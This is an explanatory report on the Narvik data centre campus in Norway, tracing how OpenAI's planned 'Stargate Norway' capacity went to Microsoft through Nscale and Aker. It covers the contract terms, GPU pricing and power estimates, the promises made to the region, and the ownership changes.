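# Microsoft's rental of the Narvik data centre once planned for OpenAI's Stargate

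## The Narvik site, the companies and the contract terms

In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 additional Nvidia GPUs at a data centre campus near Narvik in northern Norway. Nscale (2026), the London company building the campus, announced the deal on 14 April and plans to bring the chips into service in 2027. OpenAI had presented the same site as "Stargate Norway" in July 2025 and held talks about renting capacity there, but it never finalised an agreement with Nscale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

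Nscale says the campus can draw 230 megawatts (MW) of electrical power, the industry's usual measure of a data centre's size. Microsoft was already a customer there. In September 2025 Aker, a Norwegian investment company that then shared the project with Nscale, had announced a binding five-year agreement for Microsoft to take computing capacity at Narvik for about $6.2 billion (Aker, 2025).

### The companies

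Nscale is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPUs in bulk. It came out of Arkon Energy, an Australian company that provided infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining, and has used its present name only since May 2024. Josh Payne, a founder of Arkon, founded and runs Nscale. The company reported revenue of $19.1 million in 2024 and $33.0 million in 2025 in its filing for a US share sale (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). The first Microsoft contract at Narvik was worth nearly 190 times Nscale's revenue in the year it was signed. Nscale also did not have a long record of construction. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* lists the data centres the company was building when it raised $2 billion from investors in 2026. Only one of them was already running, a 30 MW site at Glomfjord, also in Norway, which uses prefabricated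 modules. Nscale had also leased space in other firms' buildings.

Aker dates from 1841, trades on the Oslo Stock Exchange and has holdings in areas ranging from energy and industrial software to seafood. Its chairman, Kjell Inge Røkke, owns a majority of Aker through a company of his own. Aker came to Narvik through Aker Horizons, a subsidiary formed in 2020 that invested in green energy and industry. In 2025, the parent company was absorbing Aker Horizons. Aker and Nscale held the Narvik project through a 50/50 joint venture, Aker Nscale, until Nscale took it over entirely in March 2026.

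Microsoft has its own data centres but also rents a great deal of capacity from other firms. Nscale (2025) announced in October an expanded deal to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs across Europe and the United States. Jon Tinter, Microsoft's president of business development and ventures, attributed the April 2026 expansion at Narvik to growing demand from Microsoft's customers in Europe. So Microsoft rents the machines from Nscale and resells access to them.

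Stargate is OpenAI's name for its programme of large data centre projects. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* calls it the company's "overarching infrastructure platform". Nscale was to design and build the Narvik site, its joint venture with Aker was to own it, and OpenAI would have been a customer.

### The site at Kvandal before July 2025

The campus lies at Kvandal, by the village of Bjerkvik in Narvik municipality, north of the Arctic Circle. The idea of putting data centres there predates the present AI boom and came from Nordkraft, not Aker. Nordkraft is a power company whose two largest owners are a regional utility group and Narvik municipality, and it started work in 2018 on a concept it called Powered Land. According to Nordkraft's *Salg av Aker Narvik-aksjer gir tilleggsutbytte for eierne* (2025), the purpose was to prepare plots for data centres close to junctions in the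 main grid, so that industry would come to the power. The alternative was to keep exporting northern Norwegian electricity and let the neighbouring countries have the jobs.

The preparation took about six years. In 2019, Nordkraft's grid business applied to build a substation. The municipal council zoned the land for data centres on 29 April 2021. Construction of the substation began in late 2022 and ended in the first quarter of 2024. Nordkraft Industrinett, the group's subsidiary for industrial grid connections, reserved 230 MW for the site with Statnett, Norway's transmission grid operator. This is evidently the 230 MW in the later announcements. The dates come from Aaktik Digital's *Søknad om anleggskonsesjon for 33 kV kabler og mellomspenningsanlegg*, a licence application for the last few hundred metres of cable from the substation to the data centre buildings.

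S&P Global (2022) reported that Aker Horizons and Nordkraft agreed in April 2022 to form a joint venture that would acquire Nordkraft's rights to Kvandal and four other sites. Aker's side would hold 80% and Nordkraft 20%. Powered Land AS, a company named after the original concept, owned the land at Kvandal. Nordkraft kept its 20% of that company until October 2025, when it sold the stake to Aker.

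Aker Horizons first planned to use the area for a green ammonia factory. Green ammonia is made from nitrogen and hydrogen, with the hydrogen split from water using renewable electricity. NS Energy put the plant at 400 to 600 MW and 350,000 tonnes a year, for use in Norway and export to Germany and the Netherlands. In May 2023 the German gas trader VNG signed a letter of intent to buy 200,000 tonnes a year. Statkraft, Norway's state-owned power company and Aker's partner in the plant, signed a ten-year electricity contract in July, but the contract depended on a final investment decision that the partners did not expect to make until 2025. In the autumn the project obtained 250 MW of grid capacity through Nordkraft Industrinett, enough for up to 1,000 tonnes of ammonia a day according to Biofuels Digest's *Aker Horizons allotted 250MW of grid capacity for its green ammonia project* (2023).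 That 250 MW may well be separate from the 230 MW at the substation.

By July 2025 Aker had shifted its plans to data centres. Its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, told investors that the company had explored green ammonia and green steel and had learned that data centres suited its sites better, according to BeBeez's *Norwegian investment firm Aker to develop Arctic data center in Narvik* (2025). Nordkraft says the search for tenants turned from data centres to ammonia and hydrogen, then back to data centres. That summer Aker had zoned land beside a finished substation, with the power already reserved and no other industry connected, but it did not yet have a confirmed user.

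Cheap electricity is the main reason to put a data centre so far north. The Narvik region has a lot of hydropower, little local demand for it and limited transmission capacity to carry the surplus away, which keeps local prices down. In its stock exchange notice of 31 July, Aker (2025) described prices as well below the European average, without giving a figure. Nordkraft, a power producer, told its owners in October 2025 that prices in northern Norway had been extremely low for a year and that, with high investment and interest rates as well, it had no room for an ordinary dividend. A campus drawing 230 MW will itself reduce the surplus.

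The cool climate also helps, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. *Datasenterindustrien i Norge*, from the trade body Norsk Datasenterindustri, lists the lower cooling load among Norway's advantages, along with renewable power. The trade body has an interest in saying so, but basic physics supports the point about cooling.

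### How a neocloud deal works

A neocloud makes its money from the difference between what customers pay to use its GPUs and what it costs to buy, house, power and finance them. The order of its steps matters because each one usually depends on the one before.

Aker supplied the power and land for the Narvik site, partly in exchange for shares in Nscale. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $285 million in cash and land in Nscale for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

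The neocloud then looks for a customer, before most of the data centre has been built. In July 2025, Aker and Nscale had committed only to a first phase of 20 MW. Aker wrote that the site could grow tenfold in later phases as customers signed contracts. Such a contract sets how much computing the neocloud will supply, from when and at what price.

Once it has the contract, the neocloud has little choice but to borrow, given the sums involved. Aker and Nscale put the cost of the first 20 MW at about $1 billion, or $50 million per megawatt, and planned to cover more than $250 million of it with their own equity. That left as much as three quarters to raise elsewhere. A lender to a company with Nscale's revenue will care less about its past earnings than about the customer's expected payments, so the borrowing depends largely on Microsoft's credit. In May Nscale (2026) announced that five lenders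 had committed $790 million to the Narvik project, and noted that the financing followed its "recently signed agreement".

The neocloud buys the GPUs and pays for the buildings that house them, then gets the machines running and hands them over in batches. Microsoft's first Narvik contract provides for deliveries in stages from 2026, with payment spread over the contract term. If Microsoft paid the $6.2 billion evenly over five years, it would pay $1.24 billion a year, but that figure is not a useful guide until the machines are running.

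The delay between signing a contract and earning revenue from it can be long. Dina (2026), in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, reported that Nscale had $38.0 billion of active and signed contracts at the end of 2025, of which only $0.5 billion was active. Its revenue for that year was $33.0 million. Figures like the $38.0 billion and the $6.2 billion are total contract values, the sums that customers may pay over the whole term. Interest on the loans falls due even if construction is late, and if the customer has a right to leave over late delivery, a delay can also lead to a loss of income.

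### Renting a building and renting GPUs

Press reports often say that a company is renting "data centre capacity", which can mean either of two arrangements. In colocation, the older one, the landlord supplies floor space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. In the newer one, the supplier also buys, installs and maintains the GPUs, and the customer uses them over a network. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025), which the companies sent to the Norwegian Competition Authority before forming their joint venture, calls this GPU-as-a-service.

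Microsoft's deals at Narvik are for running GPUs. At Sines in Portugal, different companies provide the site and the GPUs. Start Campus, a developer, has the site, Nscale installs the GPUs there, and Microsoft is the customer for the computing. The division is not complete, because in May Nscale (2026) said it would also invest €465 million in a second building on the site.

A colocation tenant owns the expensive servers and takes them when it leaves, so the landlord has only an empty hall to let. A GPU supplier owns the chips itself. If a customer leaves, the supplier has to find a use for thousands of ageing chips as well as the hall, and may still owe money on the chips. Suppliers usually protect themselves with long contracts. In their notification, Aker and Nscale describe a service in which customers pay for the time they use and the supplier spreads the cost of its GPUs over several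 customers. Microsoft's five-year agreement at Narvik is closer to leasing a whole fleet of GPUs.

### Offtakers, letters of intent and take-or-pay

An offtaker is a customer that agrees to buy a project's output. Microsoft is the offtaker for computing at Kvandal, where VNG was once going to be an offtaker for ammonia.

A letter of intent states that the parties plan a deal, normally without binding them to conclude it. VNG's letter of May 2023, for example, specified a product and a yearly quantity, but two years later the seller decided that data centres were a better use of its sites. OpenAI's public commitment to Narvik was looser. In July 2025 it wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", without promising to buy anything.

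Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. If a customer reserves 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each but needs only 600 one month, it still owes $3,000 an hour rather than $1,800. Lenders find this clause especially reassuring because the income doesn't depend on how busy the customer is. A contract can be binding without being take-or-pay. It may still let the customer pay only for what it uses, or cancel if the supplier delivers late.

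### GB300, Vera Rubin and the power each GPU needs

The two Microsoft contracts at Narvik cover different hardware. The first is for Nvidia's GB300 systems, which pair Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Grace general-purpose processors. The second, from April 2026, is for the next generation, Vera Rubin, which pairs Rubin GPUs with Vera processors. Nscale (2026) had said in March that it would be among the first companies to deploy Vera Rubin, in 2027, and that the systems would serve Microsoft at sites in Britain, Norway and elsewhere.

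A GPU count can refer to packages, the finished components that sit on the circuit board, or to the two large pieces of silicon inside each package. Nvidia sells both generations in racks called NVL72, named for the 72 packages in each rack. For a while it counted the pieces of silicon separately for Rubin and called the rack NVL144. Nscale did not say which it was counting when it announced the April deal, but it uses the name NVL72 for its Vera Rubin systems, so its 30,000 GPUs are most likely packages. They would fill about 417 racks. If Nscale were counting pieces of silicon, Microsoft would be getting half as much hardware.

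Power per GPU is a rough check on whether a site can hold the number of chips announced for it. The 2025 plan for Stargate Norway was for 100,000 GPUs on 230 MW, or 2.3 kilowatts (kW) per GPU. That figure includes the chip and its share of the general-purpose processors, networking equipment, cooling and transformer losses. In its licence application for Narvik, Aaktik Digital assumes that 100 MW of computing equipment needs about 130 MW from the grid. At the same ratio, 230 MW from the grid leaves about 177 MW for computing, or 1.8 kW per GPU, and most of the remaining 0.5 kW is used for cooling.

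For comparison, Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March 2026 for another Nscale site, in West Virginia, covering 1.35 gigawatts and around 430,000 Rubin GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026).

| Site | GPUs | Power | kW per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, 2025 plan | 100,000, generation not given | 230 MW | 2.3 | Aker |
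| Loughton, England, first stage | 23,000 GB300 | 50 MW | 2.2 | Computer Weekly |
| Barstow, Texas | 104,000 GB300 | 234 MW | 2.3 | Computer Weekly |
| Sines, Portugal, first deployment | 12,600 GB300 | about 20 MW | 1.6 | Computer Weekly |
| Sines, second building | 66,000 Rubin | 200 MW | 3.0 | Nscale |
| Mason County, West Virginia | about 430,000 Rubin | 1,350 MW | 3.1 | The Next Web |

Some of the spread must come from companies measuring different things. A power figure may cover the whole grid connection or only the computing equipment, a building may have spare capacity, and the row for the second building at Sines is based on the assumption that all the new Rubin GPUs go there. Even so, the power per GPU in the 2025 plan for Narvik is close to that of two of the three GB300 deployments, and both Rubin projects need roughly a third more. At 3.0 to 3.1 kW each, the 30,000 Rubin GPUs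 in the April contract would need 90 to 95 MW, about two fifths of the campus's power. A campus filled with only Rubin systems would hold around 75,000 GPUs, well short of the 100,000 in the original plan.

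## July 2025: OpenAI announces Stargate Norway

The plan for 100,000 GPUs became public on 31 July 2025, when Aker sent its joint announcement with Nscale and OpenAI to the Oslo Stock Exchange and OpenAI posted a shorter text on its website. The campus was to have 230 MW, with "ambitions" for another 290 MW, for a total of 520 MW. The target date for the GPUs was the end of 2026, which the project will miss. The planned 50/50 joint venture would take ownership once Aker had merged with Aker Horizons and the partners had met the closing conditions. The announcement did not give OpenAI a stake in the site or a role in financing it.

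Most of the numbers were qualified by words such as "planned" or "target". The exception was the $1 billion that Nscale and Aker had "committed" for the first phase. This figure is the total rather than an amount from each partner, since *Nscale Forms $1 Billion AI Data Center Joint Venture with Aker* (2025), a notice from Winston & Strawn, one of Nscale's law firms on the deal, describes a $1 billion project. Each partner's half of the equity was at least $125 million.

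At the plan's 2.3 kW per GPU, the first phase's 20 MW could power about 8,700 of the 100,000 GPUs. The joint venture still needed customers for the rest. At the first phase's cost per megawatt, the full 230 MW would cost about $11.5 billion. The joint venture also did not yet have all the power. When Norway's energy regulator, NVE (2025), licensed the site's electrical equipment in December, it recorded that Nordkraft's grid subsidiary had allotted Aker Nscale 130 MW in total.

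### What OpenAI committed to

OpenAI's only commitment is a sentence, nearly identical in both texts, saying that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker". It gives no number of GPUs, price, starting date or contract length, and the "option to scale over time" that follows means little without a starting amount. The only companies that the Aker announcement explicitly calls customers are Aker and Nscale, which were to get local access to OpenAI's models as "OpenAI customers".

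Neither text mentions a letter of intent. That term came from Aker (2026), which told its shareholders in May that Microsoft's new contract for 30,000 GPUs had replaced "the previous LOI with Open AI". The letter does not appear to be public, so it is unclear when the parties signed it and whether it went further than the July announcement. An ordinary letter of intent would have left OpenAI free to withdraw without paying, and Nscale free to sell the capacity to someone else. Some letters contain binding clauses, for instance on confidentiality or exclusive talks. If this one had an exclusivity clause, it did not stop Aker and Nscale from signing with Microsoft at the same site seven weeks after the July announcement. Bloomberg Law reports that OpenAI held talks about capacity but never concluded an agreement, which is also consistent with a letter that did not oblige it to buy.

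The letter was probably still worth something to Aker and Nscale, because OpenAI's name would help with investors, officials and other possible customers.

In its 17 September notice about Microsoft's first contract, unlike in the July notice, Aker (2025) called the agreement "binding", gave its length and approximate value, and wrote that its cash flow would help pay for the project. Aker marked both notices as inside information, the category in European market rules for news likely to move a share price. The July marking could refer to Aker's own investment just as well as to OpenAI's interest, so it is not evidence of a firm customer.

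### How OpenAI became an "anchor customer"

By 9:36 that morning, Norwegian time, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) had reported that OpenAI had agreed to be "an anchor customer", meaning one whose early commitment is large and firm enough to support the rest of a project. That goes well beyond welcoming an opportunity. Bloomberg's reporters may have heard something stronger from the companies, but the published texts do not support the phrase. Bloomberg Law repeated the phrase in September in its report on Nscale's $1.1 billion funding round.

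Others later described OpenAI as an existing customer. In November, Eidum (2025), in *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*, written for UiT The Arctic University of Norway, named OpenAI and Microsoft as "two key clients" of the data centre. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still called OpenAI a customer on 2 September 2026, four and a half months after Microsoft had agreed to take the capacity. Reports of the planned hardware also changed. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported a plan for 100,000 Rubin GPUs, but the July texts do not specify a GPU generation, and 230 MW would probably not be enough for that many Rubin GPUs.

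In October 2025 Aker chose its words more carefully, writing that the joint venture's business was "anchored" by the "off-take agreement" with Microsoft, "alongside the Stargate Norway project with OpenAI". This wording now made Microsoft the anchor and described OpenAI's part only as a project. But Aker called both partnerships and cited both as signs of strong commercial traction, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had signed a similar agreement.

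### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI presented Narvik as the first European site in its OpenAI for Countries programme. It had launched the programme on 7 May as part of Stargate, for governments that wanted similar infrastructure, and aimed for ten projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). Working "in coordination with the US government", OpenAI would help each country build data centres on its own territory, supply its citizens with a customised ChatGPT and set up a national fund for start-ups. In return, the partner country would invest in the wider Stargate programme.

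The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW expected in 2026. The Emirates would invest in Stargate infrastructure in the United States and make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI referred to an "agreement" and thanked President Trump for helping make it possible.

Stargate Norway had the programme's name but few of its elements. The Norwegian state was not a partner. The July texts do not mention a customised ChatGPT, a start-up fund or Norwegian money for American data centres, and OpenAI wrote only that it would talk to officials about possible collaboration. It listed Norway with a memorandum with the British government, a schools project in Estonia and its expressions of interest in the EU's AI Gigafactories initiative, then called "these projects" early-stage. Aker and Nscale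 used the EU initiative's term, "AI Gigafactory", in their headline, but OpenAI's text does not connect the Narvik site with that initiative.

### The promises to Norway

Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025) describes a closed extraordinary meeting of Narvik's municipal council about the project. Members knew beforehand only that the meeting concerned an "industrial venture", and they had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back their papers afterwards. The public announcement that followed included several promises to the region and the country. Aker and Nscale were responsible for most of these promises, so they did not lapse automatically when OpenAI dropped out as a direct customer.

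The promise to run entirely on renewable power has held up best, and it was always the easiest to keep because the region has surplus hydropower. Aker and Microsoft repeated it in September 2025, and Nscale has since signed a contract with the Swedish power company Vattenfall for 2027 to 2031, when Microsoft will be using the site. Blackridge Research's *Vattenfall and Nscale Sign Long-Term Renewable Power Deal* reports that the contract covers "a significant part" of the electricity for the first phase, which leaves some still to buy. According to a report carried by BeBeez, Vattenfall has not disclosed where the power will come from.

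Supplying waste heat to low-carbon businesses is still only a possibility. The engineering firm Norconsult is planning a system that would cool the data centre with seawater from the fjord at Bjerkvik. Its *Detaljreguleringsplan for Kjølevannsanlegg Bjerkvik* (2026) covers cooling in a first step and leaves distributing the heat to local firms for a second, which Norconsult expects to take time to settle. Supplying outside users might require a district heating licence, which cooling alone does not. The plan leaves room for later connections at Kvandal and at Lallasletta, an industrial area by the fjord, but does not name a business that would take the heat. In an illustration of how such a system works, the water returns from the data centre at 40°C and the heat goes to fish farming. Water at that temperature would be of little use to most heavy industry.

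Priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers is harder to find in later documents. Aker and Nscale had written that they would "offer" it, while OpenAI's version has them "work to provide" it. The closest match is the agreement that Aker Nscale signed with UiT in November 2025, worth 100 million kroner over ten years from January 2026. Eidum reports that the university will set up a research centre and an innovation centre, and that the innovation centre is meant to make advanced technology easier to access. The agreement fulfils a separate promise in the July announcement, to work with local universities. But Eidum does not mention any reserved GPU time, and the sum is about 0.15% of the 66 billion kroner that the article says Microsoft is spending at the site. Aker Nscale signed the agreement while people still thought OpenAI was a customer. The obligation presumably stayed with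 the company when Nscale became its sole owner in March 2026.

Surplus capacity was to go to public and private users in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. There is probably no surplus in the first 230 MW, which Aker's *First Quarter Results 2026* (2026), a presentation from May, lists as "now fully contracted". Businesses in the region may still use the machines, because Microsoft will resell access to them. Welsch (2025), in *The port town in Norway emerging as an AI hub*, an article on Microsoft's website, quotes Microsoft executive Jon Tinter on adding the facility to the company's European cloud services. A start-up in Narvik would then presumably buy computing on the same terms as customers elsewhere in Europe, without the priority that Aker and Nscale had promised. Any surplus that Nscale could offer directly would have to come from a later expansion.

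The companies also spoke of a long-term operational presence in the region. Nscale has acted on this by forming Nordscale Operations with Nordkraft to run the data centre. The new company has its main office at the site and is owned 51% by Nscale and 49% by Nordkraft.

### Was it "sovereign" computing?

Aker and its partners described the campus as infrastructure for "sovereign AI workloads across Europe" but did not define the term. Broadly, it means that a country or region can run its important digital services without depending on foreign powers, but people disagree about how much of the system has to be domestic.

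The case for the label rests partly on the data centre's location and ownership. A data centre at Kvandal is under Norwegian law. Its owners are Nscale, which is British, and a Norwegian company that held its stake directly until March 2026 and has since held it through shares in Nscale. Karianne Tung, Norway's digitalisation minister, laid the foundation stone in November 2025 and argued that data centres on Norwegian soil let the country produce critical digital services at home, as Eidum reports. Kristine Dahl Steidel, who runs Microsoft Norway, also spoke of storing data on Norwegian soil. Another argument for the label is supply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the July announcement that Europe needed more computing power. Europeans who cannot find it in Europe will have to rent it elsewhere.

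The objection is that the location and ownership of the building do not give Europeans control over what happens inside it. Nvidia, an American company, supplies the GPUs, and Washington can restrict their export. OpenAI and Microsoft are also American, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 US authorities can require American providers to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. OpenAI wrote of its programme in May 2025 that partner countries' investments would support "continued US-led AI leadership". Klassekampen introduced its article on Narvik as the story of how the town became a piece in a global game for AI dominance.

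The strength of the objection depends on what one wants from sovereignty. The Norwegian government's standard is fairly loose. Its strategy in *The data centre industry* requires the most critical services to come from data centres in Norway or allied countries. Kvandal meets that test whoever the customer is. It offers much less reassurance to anyone who worries that an American company or the US government might one day cut off a service or demand data, and a European landlord could do little to stop either.

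The change of customer hardly affects this argument, since one American company replaced another. In September 2025 Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, was already calling Narvik "a launchpad for Europe's sovereign cloud" because of Microsoft's contract. OpenAI told ITPro in April 2026 that it would get computing power in Norway through Microsoft, so its models may still run there. The claim to sovereignty would be much stronger if a European government or company had its own contract for part of the campus, but Aker says the first 230 MW has no capacity left.

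## September 2025 to March 2026: Microsoft's first contract and Nscale's full ownership

Microsoft's first contract at Narvik dates from 17 September 2025, nearly seven months before its April 2026 deal for the capacity once meant for OpenAI. The first contract probably covers about half of the campus, so the April deal changed the expected customer only for the other half.

The companies signed the contract in September, before they had formed the joint venture that was to own the campus. Aker named the venture as the party to the contract in its headline, but wrote in the text that Nscale, Aker and Microsoft had signed and that it expected to establish the venture formally by the end of the month. The partners completed the venture's formation on 13 October. Microsoft was short of capacity and may not have wanted to wait. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending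 Frenzy* (2025) described a race to find enough computing power, in which Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds by early November.

It is unclear what the contract requires if something goes wrong. Aker did not describe it as take-or-pay and wrote only that it includes "standard commercial terms and safeguards". These could include a right for Microsoft to cancel if the GPUs arrive late, or a minimum payment to protect the supplier.

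According to Eidum, Microsoft was investing 66 billion kroner in the data centre. That was close to $6.2 billion at the exchange rates of the time, so it is most likely the value of the contract. If so, it is rent that Microsoft will pay over five years, and Nscale still has to find the money to build.

### The October 2025 agreement for four sites

Aker did not give the number of GPUs in September. Nscale (2025) announced on 15 October that its contracts with Microsoft had grown to about 200,000 GB300s at four sites, including about 52,000 at Narvik.

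| Site | GB300 GPUs | Planned start of delivery | Companies first announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 104,000 | third quarter of 2026 | October 2025 |
| Narvik | 52,000 | in stages from 2026 | September 2025 |
| Loughton, England | 23,000 | first quarter of 2027 | September 2025 |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | first quarter of 2026 | October 2025 |

The four numbers add up to 191,600, which Nscale rounded up. Narvik accounts for a little over a quarter of the total and was the largest of the three European sites. Only the 116,600 GPUs in Texas and Portugal were new business, because Nscale and Microsoft had announced their plans for Loughton in September, the same month as the Narvik contract. The October announcement added only a GPU count to the existing Narvik commitment.

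Nscale corrected the announcement more than a year later, on 5 November 2026. It had originally written that Microsoft held an option on a further 700 MW in Texas from late 2027, and National Technology News repeated this in *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*. Nscale now calls that sentence incorrect and writes only that the Texas campus could grow to 700 MW. It did not change the Narvik figures. Microsoft has pulled out of Loughton, one of the four sites in the agreement, DCD reports in *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. Microsoft has also turned down an option to more than double a data centre contract, according to Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*.

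### What Microsoft pays per GPU

At $6.2 billion for 52,000 GPUs, Microsoft is paying an estimated $119,000 per GPU over the five-year term. That is about $23,800 a year, or $2.72 an hour if divided across all 8,760 hours in a year.

Both inputs are rounded, but any pair of numbers that rounds to $6.2 billion and 52,000 gives an hourly price between $2.67 and $2.77. The delivery schedule matters more. If each batch of GPUs has its own five-year term, $2.72 is about right. If the five years start with the first batch and the rest arrive evenly over the following year, Microsoft gets each GPU for four and a half years on average and pays $3.02 an hour. The contract may also cover storage, networking and technical support, in which case the GPUs cost less. The estimate is a price per hour reserved, so if Microsoft keeps the GPUs busy only 80% of the time, each hour of actual use costs it $3.40.

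Microsoft's other contracts with Nscale are a better benchmark for the Narvik price than the hourly rates that cloud companies advertise. Those rates are for customers who may rent a few GPUs and leave the next day, while Microsoft took tens of thousands for five years. People familiar with the deals told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Microsoft was committing about $23 billion to Nscale for the GPUs at the four sites. If that sum includes the $6.2 billion for Narvik, the other three sites cost $16.8 billion for 139,600 GPUs, or about $120,000 per GPU, nearly the same as Narvik's $119,000. However, the $23 billion figure comes from anonymous sources, and the contracts at the other sites may not run for five years.

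Two other totals appeared in the press in October 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) cites CNBC and the Financial Times for a value of up to $24 billion, while National Technology News cites the Financial Times for up to $14 billion, an estimate based on "comparable per-GPU contract values". Both totals probably come from applying the Narvik price of $119,000 per GPU to different numbers of GPUs. At that price, 200,000 GPUs cost $23.8 billion, and the 116,600 new ones in Texas and Portugal cost $13.9 billion. If so, neither total is evidence of the market price, because both assume that Microsoft pays the same everywhere as at Narvik.

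The price looks low compared with the cost of building. In July 2025 Aker and Nscale had expected to spend about $50 million per megawatt on the first phase. At 2.3 kW per GPU, that is $115,000 for each GPU, including its share of the building and equipment. Over five years, Microsoft would pay only about $4,000 more than that per GPU. Electricity would take $3,000 of the difference at an illustrative price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving about $1,000 for staff and interest.

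The partners probably didn't expect to lose money when they signed a contract on those terms. The cost of the first 20 MW may well have included work for the whole site, such as roads and groundworks, that later phases don't repeat. The hall and the grid connection will also last much longer than five years, and the GPUs may still bring in some rent after Microsoft's term ends. But if the July estimate was roughly right, most of the profit from the first contract depends on cheaper construction or on income after about 2031, which nobody can contract for yet.

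### How much of the campus was left for OpenAI

Neither Aker nor Nscale said in 2025 how many megawatts Microsoft had taken, but we can estimate it from the number of GPUs. The 52,000 GPUs at Narvik would need 120 MW at the power per GPU that Nscale planned for Texas, 113 MW at the Loughton rate, and about 83 MW at the lower rate that Computer Weekly gives for Sines.

The most likely answer is 115 MW, half of the 230 MW. According to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*, Nscale may double the loan it obtained in May 2026 to add "a further 115 megawatts". If doubling the loan pays for another 115 MW, the original loan presumably covers the first 115 MW.

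This also fits OpenAI's reported plans. According to Quartz (2026), a source told CNBC that OpenAI had wanted to lease roughly half of the campus. This is a single anonymous source who spoke after the talks had failed, but the figure agrees with the estimate from the GPU counts. In *Microsoft inks $6.2 billion AI compute deal in Norway*, RCR Wireless News had expected the site to serve Microsoft, OpenAI and possibly others. The campus had room for both companies, so Aker was not promising the same capacity to both when it listed them together in October 2025.

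Half of the campus would have held about 50,000 GB300s, or 37,000 to 38,000 Rubin GPUs, so after 17 September OpenAI could have had at most about half of the 100,000 GPUs in the July plan unless the companies expanded the site.

OpenAI's half was also less certain to get electricity. Microsoft's order would use nearly all of the 130 MW that Aker Nscale had been allotted by December 2025. Nordkraft's grid subsidiary had reserved the remaining 100 MW for the site, but Aker Nscale apparently did not yet have the right to use it. An OpenAI contract signed that winter would have depended mostly on power the joint venture still had to obtain.

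### The March 2026 plan for Vera Rubin

On 16 March 2026 Nscale announced that it would bring more than 100,000 GPUs to Europe and start deploying Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in Norway and elsewhere in 2027. It said it would be the first provider other than Microsoft to deploy them. Nscale did not break down the 100,000 by site or chip generation, and it did not mention the 52,000 GB300s that Microsoft had ordered for Narvik. The announcement therefore does not show whether Microsoft had swapped that order for the newer chips, as a customer still waiting for delivery might.

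The Rubin GPUs probably did not replace the GB300s in Microsoft's earlier deal. In the same announcement, Nscale listed Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB300, among the systems for 2027. A month later, Nscale presented the Rubin GPUs as an expansion of the previous deal, and Bloomberg Law called them "additional" and wrote that they built on the $6.2 billion commitment. In Portugal, Nscale likewise announced more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs in May on top of the 12,600 GPUs that Microsoft had already ordered, without replacing any.

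The power figures also suggest that the first order remained in place. In May 2026 Aker told its investors that the 230 MW were fully contracted. The 30,000 Rubin GPUs in the April deal need only 90 to 95 MW. The GB300s in the first order would account for most of the rest, bringing the total to between 205 and 215 MW.

Nscale's Texas site gives some reason for caution about the 52,000 figure. Microsoft's October 2025 order there was for GB300s only, but in August 2026 Nscale raised money to fill the Ward County campus with both GB300 and Vera Rubin systems. The Rubin systems may be an addition here too, since the computing equipment is now due to draw about 275 MW, while the original plan was for a campus of about 240 MW. Or Microsoft may have exchanged some of its GB300s for newer chips. If it could do that in Texas, it might have a similar right at Narvik, and the 52,000 could then change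 without anyone cancelling the contract. A straight swap would reduce the number, because 115 MW can power far fewer Rubin GPUs.

Most of the 100,000 were probably new. The Rubin orders that Nscale announced for Narvik and Sines over the following two months come to more than 96,000, while the three European sites in the 2025 agreement had a total of 87,600 GB300s. Nscale was now giving 2027 as the year for Grace Blackwell as well as Vera Rubin, which doesn't quite fit Microsoft's contract, since that provides for deliveries at Narvik from 2026. Nscale may have meant only the later batches.

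### Aker exchanges its half for Nscale shares

Aker and Nscale finalised their joint venture on 13 October 2025, the same day Aker completed its purchase of Nscale shares. The new company, Aker Nscale, had its head office at Fornebu, where Aker is also based, and operational staff in Narvik. Aker named Kristian Røkke chief executive of the new company.

When it joined Nscale's funding round in September, Aker (2025) told its shareholders that it could convert its half of the 50/50 venture into Nscale shares if Nscale went public. If that happened, Aker was always likely to end up as a shareholder of Nscale rather than a direct owner at Narvik.

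On 9 March 2026 Nscale announced a funding round of about $2 billion, which valued it at about $14.6 billion including the new money. Aker said in a notice that morning that it would invest $350 million in cash and hand over its half of Aker Nscale in return for shares (Aker, 2026). It would also receive in full an earlier earn-out, an additional payment that usually depends on a business meeting agreed targets. The joint venture agreement would end, along with the right to convert at a share sale. Aker completed all three parts of the deal on 27 March (Aker, 2026).

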